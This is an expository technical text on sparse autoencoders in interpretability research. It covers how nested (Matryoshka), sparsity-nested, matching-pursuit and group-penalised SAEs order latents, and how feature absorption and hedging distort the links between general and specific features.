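One control is to score links chosen at random from the same dictionary. The expected score is 0.5 for abstractness and dominance. For sibling similarity it depends on the network: two random latents typically score about 0.6 for CLIP but about 0.02 for DINOv2, so a score of 0.6 would be high only for DINOv2. For coverage, the expected score is the share of inputs on which the parent is active, so the random parents should fire about as often as the proposed ones. Otherwise, dense latents will look like good parents.

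A dictionary of 24,576 latents has about 600 million ordered pairs, so some unrelated pairs will pass almost any threshold for a link by chance. Researchers should therefore score links on data they did not use to find them. Grandien and colleagues did this for CLIP and DINOv2, building each graph from 500,000 images and evaluating it on another 500,000.

The rule for drawing links also needs checking, because a graph's existence is not evidence of a hierarchy. On CLIP, the coverage rule produced no links for the MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time. Masked cosine similarity produced a graph of about 500 latents, but parents were active on only 12% of their children's activations, and the child was more specific than the parent on only 3% of links.

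If a method builds parent-child links into training, its results should be compared with links between separately trained SAEs. Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs of increasing width independently, then linked them with the similarity rule from their feature-forest SAE. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, parents were active on 66% of their children's activations in this control and 77% in the feature forest. In a Qwen model, the figures were 31% and 35%. Most of the agreement between parents and children therefore doesn't depend on training the levels together. The extra agreement isn't clear evidence about the network, because the feature forest's training directly rewards parents that match the sum of their children.

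Finally, researchers should repeat training from different random seeds. Grandien and colleagues trained each SAE three times and found the graphs' overall statistics were stable. For example, an ordinary TopK SAE for CLIP gave graphs of about 2,120 latents, with a standard deviation of 42. They conclude that the structures are not sensitive to the training process, but graphs of the same size can contain different links. A stricter test would match the latents from different runs and count how many links recur.

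Few links may pass that test. If latents recur at the 30% rate that Paulo and Belrose found, and the two ends of a link recur independently, a second run would contain both ends of only about 9% of links. General latents may recur more often than specific ones, however. Paulo and Belrose also found that, in the small language model Pythia-160M, latents from different runs matched less well as dictionaries got wider. The most specific children, which tend to appear only in wide dictionaries, may therefore be the least reliable part of a hierarchy. Even links that recur could be artefacts, because every run uses the same training objective, which may distort the features in the same way each time.

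## How does nested training put general features before specific ones?

In an ordinary SAE, the punctuation latent can stop firing on commas once a comma latent can represent them alone. Nested training discourages this because, at every training step, the early latents in the dictionary have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, and leaving commas to a later latent makes that reconstruction worse. An SAE trained this way is called a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues developed the version that nests dictionaries of different widths, but the idea of nested training is about ten years older.

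### From random cut-offs to fixed sizes

Nested dropout, which deletes every unit after a random cut-off, already contained the principle. Rippel and colleagues drew the cut-off b from a geometric distribution:

P(b) = ρ^(b−1) (1 − ρ)

Unit j is then present with probability ρ^(j−1). If ρ is 0.9, the first unit is always present, the tenth is present 39% of the time, and the fiftieth less than 1% of the time. Rippel and colleagues showed that the information each unit adds is weighted by this probability during training, so the most informative units should come first. The argument has a limit that matters for SAEs. If the cut-off never falls between two neighbouring units, they are always present or absent together, so nothing determines their order.

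They wanted ordered codes for fast search, in which a computer compares the first few units of two codes and checks more only when necessary. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) had a similar purpose but replaced the random cut-off with a short list of fixed sizes. For an image classifier with a 2,048-dimensional output, the nine sizes doubled from 8 to 2,048. At each training step, a separate linear classifier predicted the image's class from each prefix, and the training loss was the sum of the nine classifiers' losses. Each prefix was at least as accurate as a network trained separately at that size. Intermediate sizes also worked well, although training never used them directly.

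The researchers also grouped ImageNet's classes into 31 superclasses. As the prefix got shorter, accuracy dropped quickly on the 1,000 original classes but much less on the superclasses. With a prefix of eight dimensions, for example, the model could misclassify a boa as something else in the same superclass. Networks trained separately at each size showed the same coarse-to-fine pattern, so the coarseness seems to come from having few dimensions. Nesting keeps the coarse code in place as the representation gets larger.

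### A sum over prefixes

A width-nested SAE computes its latents' activations once, in the usual way, and then makes several reconstructions from them. If dᵢ is the direction of the i-th latent and fᵢ its activation, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂ₘ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

The loss adds up the errors of these reconstructions over a set M of prefix lengths:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αA, summing over every m in M

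A is the usual extra term that revives dead latents, and α is its weight. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each of the first 2,048 latents affects all five errors, while each of the last 34,816 affects only one.

The smallest prefix has to reconstruct every token in the training data with 2,048 latents. A comma latent reduces its error only on commas, while a punctuation latent reduces it on every punctuation mark, so the general latent is usually the better use of an early place. Later latents can then specialise in whatever the early ones leave over. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first sixteenth of the dictionary supplied about 22 of the 32 active latents. The prefixes had no separate sparsity targets, because BatchTopK chose the active latents from the whole dictionary at once. (Sparsity-nested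 SAEs vary the number of active latents instead of the width.)

The lengths in M can be fixed or random. For artificial data and the model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues used ten prefixes per batch, with lengths drawn from a distribution that favours short ones. They always included the full dictionary, so even the last latents took part in every training step, unlike the late units in nested dropout. They switched to fixed lengths for Gemma after comparing the two methods on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. Random lengths did about as well on most tests and slightly worse on two.

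Rippel and colleagues' argument about order implies that fixed prefixes leave some pairs of latents unordered, which is a drawback for learning hierarchies. If the punctuation latent and the comma latent are both among the first 2,048, every prefix contains both, and nothing in the nested loss discourages absorption between them. Random prefixes can separate any two latents, but they seldom separate two that are close together in the order.

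### The comma example again

In the two-direction example, the activation is w₁ + w₂ on commas, which are 10% of tokens, and w₁ on other punctuation marks, which are 20%. Suppose a dictionary has two latents and is trained on prefixes of one and two latents. In the faithful dictionary, the first latent fires along w₁ on every punctuation mark, so the one-latent prefix leaves an error of w₂ on a comma, with squared length 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the first latent doesn't fire on commas, so the error is w₁ + w₂, with squared length 2.

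| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Error on a comma, first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Average error, first latent only | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Average error, both latents | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss includes only the bottom row, where the dictionaries tie, so the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower total loss. The nested loss also includes the row above, where the faithful dictionary's loss is 0.1 lower. If each prefix has its own L1 penalty with weight λ, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.1λ in the one-latent prefix and 0.059λ in the full dictionary. Absorption therefore lowers the total nested loss only if λ is above about 0.63.

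But the faithful dictionary isn't the best one under the nested loss either. Suppose that the first latent's direction tilts from w₁ towards w₂ by an angle θ. It then reconstructs other punctuation slightly worse and commas better, and the average error of the one-latent prefix is

0.2 − 0.1(cos 2θ + sin 2θ)

The error is lowest at θ = 22.5°, where it is 0.059 instead of 0.1. A latent that has to represent punctuation by itself does best with some "comma" mixed into its direction, which is called feature hedging.

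The full-dictionary term partly reverses the first latent's tilt. On a full stop, the tilted latent adds a little of w₂ that shouldn't be there, and the second latent can't remove it because activations can't be negative. If the second latent handles commas, this adds an error of 0.1(1 − cos 2θ), and the sum of the two errors is lowest at a tilt of about 13.3°. The first latent then no longer misses commas, but it isn't a pure punctuation latent, because it fires at a strength of 1.20 on commas and 0.97 on other punctuation.

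### Artificial features and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on their 20-dimensional artificial data with parent and child features. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with as many latents as there were features. The ordinary SAE showed absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing when a child feature was present, and each latent matched one true feature with only slight overlap.

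The slight overlap is probably hedging. In an earlier version of this experiment, parent latents fired somewhat more strongly when their children were present, just as the tilted punctuation latent does on commas. That version recovered the true features on most runs but not all. The researchers also made the test easier by setting the number of latents and the average number active to their true values, which nobody knows for a real network.

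In the test on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both general and specific latents. It kept a general latent for female words, which an ordinary SAE of the same width did not. This latent's activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original latent in the 300-latent SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent for female names that activated on both names.

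In a broader comparison, the wide Matryoshka SAE also contained closer matches to the latents of the smallest SAEs than the wide ordinary SAE did, for most parts of the network. But those latents may not closely match the network's own features, because small SAEs hedge too.

### What improved on Gemma 2 2B

The largest experiments used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs with different sparsity levels on 500 million tokens each, and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the closest alternative, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, produced the following results.

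| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The drop in absorption is large, and Jin and colleagues also found a drop. Theirs was smaller, probably because they allowed 100 active latents and absorption is less severe in less sparse dictionaries. Both results concern spelling, so they show only that the general latents for first letters survived.

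Bussmann and colleagues also measured how similar each latent's direction was to that of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. The average similarity was considerably lower for the Matryoshka SAEs. That fits the comma example, where absorption makes the two directions more similar. When they trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries of increasing width, the latents shared more information as width grew for BatchTopK, but roughly the same amount for Matryoshka.

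Sparse probing tests whether single latents match useful concepts. A simple classifier uses the most relevant latent to make a yes-or-no judgement, for example about a person's profession or a text's language. Across 35 such tasks, the Matryoshka SAEs did better than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and better than all the other designs when few latents were active.

The results were clearer on two tests of concept erasure, where the Matryoshka SAEs did significantly better than all six alternatives. In spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which all the nurses are women, and then switch off the latents for gender. If those latents represent gender and little else, the classifier should get better at recognising the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether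 only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Reconstruction was slightly worse, as one would expect if absorption is an efficient way to be sparse. But the two percentage points may overstate the loss. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its predictions worsened about as much as with the other designs, at least when many latents were active. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write explanations of 1,000 latents and use them to predict when each would fire. The Matryoshka latents were about as easy to explain as the BatchTopK ones.

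The results across dictionary widths bear most directly on feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As width grew, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse. In an earlier run on layer 8, absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs stayed near 0.03 as the number of latents rose from 2,304 to 36,864, while in ordinary SAEs it climbed to about 0.29.

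The method had no clear advantage on a small model trained to play chess, where researchers know which board features to look for. With more than about 150 active latents, it did slightly worse than other designs. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the model having only 512 dimensions. The chess test measures whether latents match individual board features and can together reconstruct the board. It doesn't measure whether general features remain intact alongside specific ones, so it could easily miss the method's main benefit.

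Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. With three prefixes instead of five, the reconstructions disturbed Gemma's predictions less, but absorption was higher. Increasing the number to ten reduced absorption a little further but made predictions and interpretability clearly worse.

### Hedging in the early prefixes

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but worsen another distortion, hedging. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as a dictionary gets narrower. Each early prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges.

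They demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE. The parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the child was present on a fifth of those. The latent learned a mixture in which the child's component was about a quarter as large as the parent's. (For these frequencies, the formula that gives 22.5° for the comma example gives a ratio of 0.24.) A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

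Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When two features merely tended to occur together, the latent for one picked up some of the other, although a strong enough penalty could prevent this. When they tended to avoid each other, the latent for one picked up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty made no difference. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both perfectly in either case. An early latent in a Matryoshka SAE may therefore contain traces of features that are neither its parents nor its children.

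Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by training SAEs of various widths, adding 64 latents to each, and continuing training. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents for comparison. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, its direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. The movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. Bussmann and colleagues' first prefix has 2,048 latents, which is well within the range where hedging is worst.

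In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The style-sheet latent is plausibly a child of the "rel" latent, and part of its direction had been mixed into the parent.

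Hedging and absorption distort the parent latent in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's loss a weight β, hoping that the two effects would cancel. A weight of 1 on every prefix gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and a weight of 0 on all but the full dictionary gives an ordinary one. In the comma example, the tilt caused by hedging satisfies

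tan 2θ = β / (1 + β)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 therefore reduces the tilt from 13.3° to 5.7°, and a moderate sparsity penalty could offset the rest.

In artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the one-latent prefix gave a nearly perfect dictionary. The researchers started training from the correct solution, so this shows that training would stay close to that solution but not that it would reach it from a random start. When the three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still contained some of the most common child and lost some activation to the rarest one. No single weight can suit every child, and Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

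On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used a dictionary of 32,768 latents with five prefixes, the smallest with 128 latents. The best setting gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third of the weight of the full dictionary. Over ten training runs per setting, this setting did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. But spurious correlation removal improved with heavier weights on the smaller prefixes. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are both erasure tests and should measure the same thing, and the researchers can't explain why they disagree.

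Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds, but decided against them. This brought the quality of Gemma's predictions up to that of an ordinary SAE but made absorption and spurious correlation removal worse. With their five prefixes, that rule would give the smallest one only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. The two findings are compatible because reducing the early weights a little seems to help, while reducing them a lot brings absorption back.

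They also tried preventing the larger prefixes' errors from changing the earlier latents. In the comma example, this would remove the pull back from 22.5°, so we would expect less absorption and more hedging. The results were consistent with that. Absorption fell in the sparsest dictionaries, but probing, spurious correlation removal and Gemma's predictions all got worse.

### Do the same latents come first every time?

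Nested training also doesn't guarantee that two runs put the same features first. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) look for a small core of latents that stay useful when training starts again. They score the latents in the smallest prefix of a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent scores highly if it fires strongly along directions that Gemma's next-token predictions are sensitive to. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.

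They then train a new Matryoshka SAE in which this core belongs to every prefix. The new SAE inherits only the core latents' encoder directions, which stay frozen. Everything else starts from random values, including the direction each core latent adds to the reconstruction. After training, they select a new core from the old core and the new SAE's smallest prefix, and repeat. They ran seven rounds of 500 million tokens each, and 197 latents were in the core after both of the last two rounds.

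As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another SAE with 197 random directions as its core. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, while the distilled core stayed in use. The distilled directions therefore carry information that later SAEs can use. SAEs built around the distilled core also had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs, but at the lowest L0 values their latents became much harder to explain automatically.

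This is weaker evidence of consistency than independent runs arriving at the same latents would be. Each round starts with the previous core in place, so the 197 latents had to remain useful, but no run had to find them again from scratch. The result also depended on sparsity, since substantial numbers of latents carried over between rounds only at targets of 160 and 320 active latents. Freezing an encoder direction doesn't completely fix a latent's meaning, because the latent's threshold and its contribution to the reconstruction can still change.

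Even if all 197 latents were perfectly reproducible, that would cover only 0.3% of the dictionary. The selection also favours latents that affect Gemma's predictions, and these may not be the most general ones.

### An early position does not make a latent a parent

The nested loss rewards early latents for removing error, and how much error a latent removes depends on both the strength and the frequency of its feature. A parent feature is at least as common as its child but may be much weaker. Suppose the comma component is three times as strong as before, so a comma gives w₁ + 3w₂. If the punctuation latent comes first and fires along w₁, it leaves an error of 3w₂ on every comma, and the average error of the one-latent prefix is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

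Suppose instead that the first latent points along w₁ + 3w₂ and fires only on commas, while the second points along w₁ and fires only on other punctuation. The first latent alone then leaves an average error of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the full dictionary again has no error. This dictionary has a much lower nested loss, even though the specific latent comes first and the general latent still doesn't fire on commas. Nested training therefore keeps a general feature intact only if the feature is strong or common enough to come early in the dictionary.

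The order is even less informative about unrelated concepts. A latent for commas will probably come before a latent for heraldry because commas are far more common, but heraldry is the broader subject, and neither is a parent of the other. Even when a general latent does come before its children, the order doesn't show which later latents are its children. The first two groups in the Gemma dictionary contain 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so there are about 8.4 million possible pairs of an earlier and a later latent.

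Finding the real links still requires tests such as activation coverage, and those can fail here too, as Cao and colleagues showed with an unrelated pair from a Matryoshka SAE. Hedging can also distort the correlation between a parent's strength and its child's. If the strength s of the comma component varies, the tilted punctuation latent fires at cos θ + s·sin θ, which rises with s, whereas a faithful punctuation latent would always fire at 1. A positive correlation may therefore reflect hedging rather than a well-learned hierarchy.

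### Which published dictionaries use it?

Google DeepMind has adopted nested training for its main public collection of dictionaries, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The collection includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and one million latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because of earlier evidence that it reduces absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses these SAEs in its experiments, describes the loss as a weighted sum over nested widths.

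SAEBench also offers Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and Martin-Linares and Ling started from these. The first-letter experiments used the original Gemma Scope, which came out in 2024, before width-nested SAEs existed. Anyone looking for general latents therefore needs to know which generation of Gemma Scope they are using.

McDougall and colleagues also used the order of the latents to get a starting point for models that span several layers. They took the early latents from each single-layer SAE, but many of these represented much the same concept at different layers, so they skipped any that were too similar to ones they had already taken. This method treats the order as a ranking by importance, which the loss supports, and doesn't require early latents to be parents of later ones.

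The team's descriptions differ on how much the method has solved. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the public page for the tools, says Matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws", but McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. Their release includes SAEs trained from several random seeds at selected layers, which researchers could use to check whether the same early latents recur across seeds.

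Another part of the training may suppress the most general features. McDougall and colleagues penalize latents that fire very often, and report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminates all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are often hard to interpret, but a latent for all punctuation could easily exceed that limit. If one of these dictionaries lacks a punctuation latent, this penalty may be the reason, rather than absorption or anything about Gemma 3.

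## Can the order come from the number of active features instead of the dictionary's width?

Width-nested training gives each latent a fixed place in the dictionary, but latents can also be ranked separately on each token by how much of the activation they account for. A training scheme can then train the dictionary so that the few strongest latents already give a rough description of the input. A latent's rank on a token is not always a sign of how general it is.

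### A loss over several numbers of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Their SAE computes its activations once and then makes several reconstructions, each from a different number of latents:

loss = α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ latents with the highest activations on that input, and αᵢ is a weight. In the main experiments, k started at 64 and roughly doubled each time until it reached the full width of the dictionary. The selections are nested, because the 64 strongest latents are also among the 128 strongest.

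The strongest latents are used in every reconstruction. If they described only a detail of the image, the error at k = 64 would be large even if the full reconstruction were good, so they have to give a rough description by themselves, which weaker latents refine. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried weighting the reconstructions equally and using "reverse" weights, which count the sparsest reconstruction most. They expect low values of k to capture coarse concepts and high values to add detail.

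But the loss rewards any latent that reconstructs an input well with few other latents active, and a specific latent may do that best. In the two-direction comma example, suppose training uses k = 1 and k = 2. In the faithful dictionary, a comma activates the punctuation and comma latents equally, so either one alone leaves an error of 1, whereas the comma latent in the absorbed dictionary reconstructs a comma perfectly by itself.

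| Average error | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Width-nested: first latent only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sparsity-nested: strongest latent only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both latents | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of nesting have opposite effects on absorption. The sparsity-nested loss favours it, even without a sparsity penalty. If the dictionary had room for only one punctuation latent, the loss would favour a general one, since that latent would have to represent full stops and question marks too. When the dictionary has room for one latent per mark, the specific latents do better at k = 1.

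A language-model result from Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fits this. Their paper, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, applied the same idea to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and a loss at every k from 1 to 128. Their single SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. Its latents were also about as easy to explain with 128 active as with 32, while ordinary TopK latents got harder to explain. But its latents tended to fire more strongly and less often than those of standard SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the loss encourages latents that can reconstruct an input accurately on their own, and such latents are likely to be specific.

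A small k can also make an SAE mix correlated features together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in this way, and the error affected every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents. In a sparsity-nested SAE, the loss terms with larger k should limit this mixing, but the terms with small k still reward it.

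### What the CLIP experiments found

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on the embeddings of captioned images and tested on ImageNet. After training, they removed the limit on k and used every latent with a positive activation. They report sparsity as the share of latents that are zero. The table lists the equivalent L0 for dictionaries of 6,144 latents.

| SAE | L0 | Variance unexplained | Dead latents after training |
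|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | about 310 | 17.2% | 335 |
| TopK, k = 256 | about 610 | 1.1% | 296 |
| ReLU, weak penalty | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Sparsity-nested, reverse weights | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 4 |
| Sparsity-nested, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 22 |

The nested SAEs reconstructed the embeddings more accurately than the TopK SAEs and used fewer latents than this ReLU SAE. They also improved on both measures as the dictionary got wider, which none of the other designs did consistently. But these CLIP embeddings have only 768 entries. An SAE that uses about 1,050 latents describes an embedding with more numbers than the embedding itself contains, so near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are good.

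A more relevant test kept only the strongest latents and gradually increased their number. With very few latents, the nested SAE did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained at k = 32. It soon overtook the TopK SAE, which stopped improving shortly after 32 latents. So the strongest latents give a usable rough description. But the test measures only how much they explain, and they could be broad concepts or very specific ones that happen to fit the image. It therefore doesn't establish the learned hierarchy that Zaigrajew and colleagues infer from it.

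The results on naming were mixed. The researchers compared each latent's direction with CLIP's embeddings of common caption words. They accepted a name if its cosine was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and allowed one name per latent. In the smallest dictionaries, the nested SAEs had 140 named latents with reverse weights and 125 with equal weights, compared with 238 for the TopK SAE with k = 64 and 29 for the ReLU SAE in the table. Only the nested SAEs in that comparison had a valid latent for "face".

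This method probably undercounts general latents. A latent for dogs might match several breed names about equally well, and would then fail the requirement that the best word be twice as close as the next. The lower count for nested SAEs is therefore not good evidence that they lack general concepts.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used the named latents to look for bias in a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA's celebrity photographs. They increased one latent at a time, decoded the result into an embedding and reran the classifier. For one photograph of a woman, increasing "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female. These shifts agreed with a statistical analysis of the data set. The latents evidently carry information that the classifier uses, but each edit changed only one latent, so the experiment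 doesn't test relations between general and specific latents.

### Matching pursuit, one latent at a time

The SAEs described so far compute all their activations in one pass. The MP-SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks latents one at a time using matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It keeps track of a residual, the part of the activation that it has not yet explained. The residual starts as the activation minus the SAE's constant vector, and each step does the following:

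1. Take the dot product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the latent with the largest product and use that product as its activation.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.

For example, take a dictionary with three directions of length 1: punctuation (1, 0, 0), comma (0, 1, 0) and bracket (0.8, 0, 0.6). The bracket direction overlaps with punctuation. Suppose a comma gives the activation (3, 1, 0) and the constant vector is zero.

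| Step | Residual | Punctuation | Comma | Bracket | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | punctuation, at 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | comma, at 1 |
| End | (0, 0, 0) | | | | |

The bracket latent scored well at first only because brackets share features with other punctuation. Once the punctuation latent accounts for that shared part, the bracket latent scores zero. A TopK SAE that kept the two largest products from the first row would choose punctuation and bracket, and miss the comma. A trained encoder can learn to correct for such overlaps, but it must use the same weights for every input.

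In this example, the latent that explains more is also the more general one. As with width-nested training, a strong enough comma component would reverse the order. Park and colleagues' geometry allows this, because a refinement must be perpendicular to its parent but doesn't have to be shorter.

Now suppose a bracket gives (4, 0, 1). The punctuation latent scores 4 and the bracket latent 3.8, so the algorithm picks punctuation first, leaving (0, 0, 1). The bracket latent then fires at 0.6 and leaves (−0.48, 0, 0.64), which none of the three latents can reduce. Activations of 2.67 for punctuation and 1.67 for bracket would have reconstructed the input exactly, but the algorithm is greedy and cannot lower an earlier activation. If the bracket latent had instead been (0, 0, 1), which is only what brackets add to punctuation, the second step would have left no error. The method therefore works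 best when later latents are perpendicular to earlier ones.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls the ideal arrangement conditional orthogonality, in which latents at different levels are perpendicular but latents at the same level may overlap. The researchers present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but it is stricter because it also requires unrelated concepts at different levels to be perpendicular.

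Matching pursuit doesn't guarantee conditional orthogonality. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen but may overlap with earlier ones, as the −0.48 in the bracket example shows. In practice, residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the previously chosen features.

### A test with overlapping siblings

The researchers tested this on artificial data adapted from Bussmann and colleagues. The data has 20 features, 11 of them at the top level, and three of those 11 have three children each. Every input contains one top-level feature and at most one of its children. The researchers kept features at different levels perpendicular and raised the overlap between siblings from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They measured separately how well each dictionary reproduced the overlap within levels and the separation between levels.

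At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered the features and their strengths exactly. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A width-nested Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption on only some runs, and it made siblings point away from each other when they should have been perpendicular. At 0.6, the MP-SAE recovered only part of the overlap between siblings. At 0.9, every method got worse, and the MP-SAE kept the levels separate but misrepresented the siblings.

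The test favors the MP-SAE in two ways. First, the levels were always perpendicular, as its design assumes. Second, the other SAEs had to meet an L0 of 1.36, the true average, while the MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the residual was small or its set of active latents stopped changing. So it faced less of the sparsity pressure that causes absorption, which may explain part of its advantage.

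The MP-SAE recovered the right directions for both parents and children on this test, but the order in which it picked them could not have shown which was the parent. Parents and children had strengths drawn from the same distribution, with a mean of 1.5, so a child was stronger than its parent about half the time. In those cases, matching pursuit would choose the child first even with a perfect dictionary.

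### MP-SAEs on trained networks

On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAEs explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Their dictionaries contained more overlapping directions, but the latents they chose for each input overlapped less. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. The punctuation and bracket latents behave this way on a comma, since both are in the dictionary but choosing one makes the other unnecessary.

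The number of active latents can also change after training. Each further step of matching pursuit lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, while TopK SAEs often got worse when they used more active latents than in training. A reader can therefore follow a description to any depth, but still has to check whether the early latents are general.

The researchers also trained SAEs on CLIP's image and caption embeddings together. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that responded either to images or to text, but many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both. The suggested explanation is that early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, and later steps find the shared concepts. If so, a latent for "image" might come before one for "zebra". The "image" latent would explain a lot and apply to many inputs, but it would not be a parent of "zebra", because zebras also appear in captions.

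None of these results tests links between parents and children, and the coverage rule found no such links in the MP-SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP. The MP-SAE's designers describe it as a tool for finding certain kinds of structure, not as a superior design, and warn that its assumptions may fit flat or categorical concepts poorly.

### Whole digits before pen strokes

Handwritten digits provide the clearest case of features that explain more without being more general. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained an MP-SAE with 1,000 latents directly on the images, using ten latents per image. The latents with the highest average activations looked like whole digits, and the algorithm tended to select them early. Later latents added pen strokes that corrected the outline. For one image of a zero with a stroke inside it, two latents were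 enough to reproduce the overall shape.

The reconstruction goes from coarse to fine, in that a rough shape comes before its details. But Costa and colleagues found that latents with higher average activations tended to fire slightly less often. A parent has to occur at least as often as its child, so this is the opposite of what we would expect from a hierarchy of concepts. A curved stroke can appear in a zero, a six or a nine, while a latent for a whole zero fits mainly zeros. The stroke is a part of the digit, and neither is a more general version of the other.

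### Different penalties for different groups

A third way to create an order is to change the cost of activating a latent. Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption lowers the sparsity cost when every latent has the same penalty. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, instead divide the dictionary into five groups, each with half the penalty of the one before:

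λₖ = λ_base × 0.5ᵏ

They call this design the EWG-SAE, for "exponentially weighted group". The last group has a sixteenth of the first group's penalty.

The comma example shows how this could help. Suppose the punctuation latent has L1 coefficient λ_p and the comma latent has λ_c. Absorption removes 0.1λ_p from the total penalty, because the punctuation latent no longer fires on commas, and adds 0.041λ_c, because the comma latent has to fire at √2 instead of 1. The total falls only if λ_p is more than about 0.41 times λ_c. If the punctuation latent is one group later than the comma latent, the ratio is 0.5 and absorption still lowers the total, but at two groups later the ratio is 0.25 and absorption raises it.

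This works only if general latents end up in the groups with lower penalties. Putting a latent in one of those groups reduces the total penalty most when the latent's total activation is high, which depends on how often and how strongly it fires. When strengths are similar, the general latent has the higher total, so ordering latents by penalty also orders them by generality. But a specific latent that fires strongly enough can have a higher total than its parent. If both latents are in the same group, their penalties are equal and absorption still reduces the total penalty.

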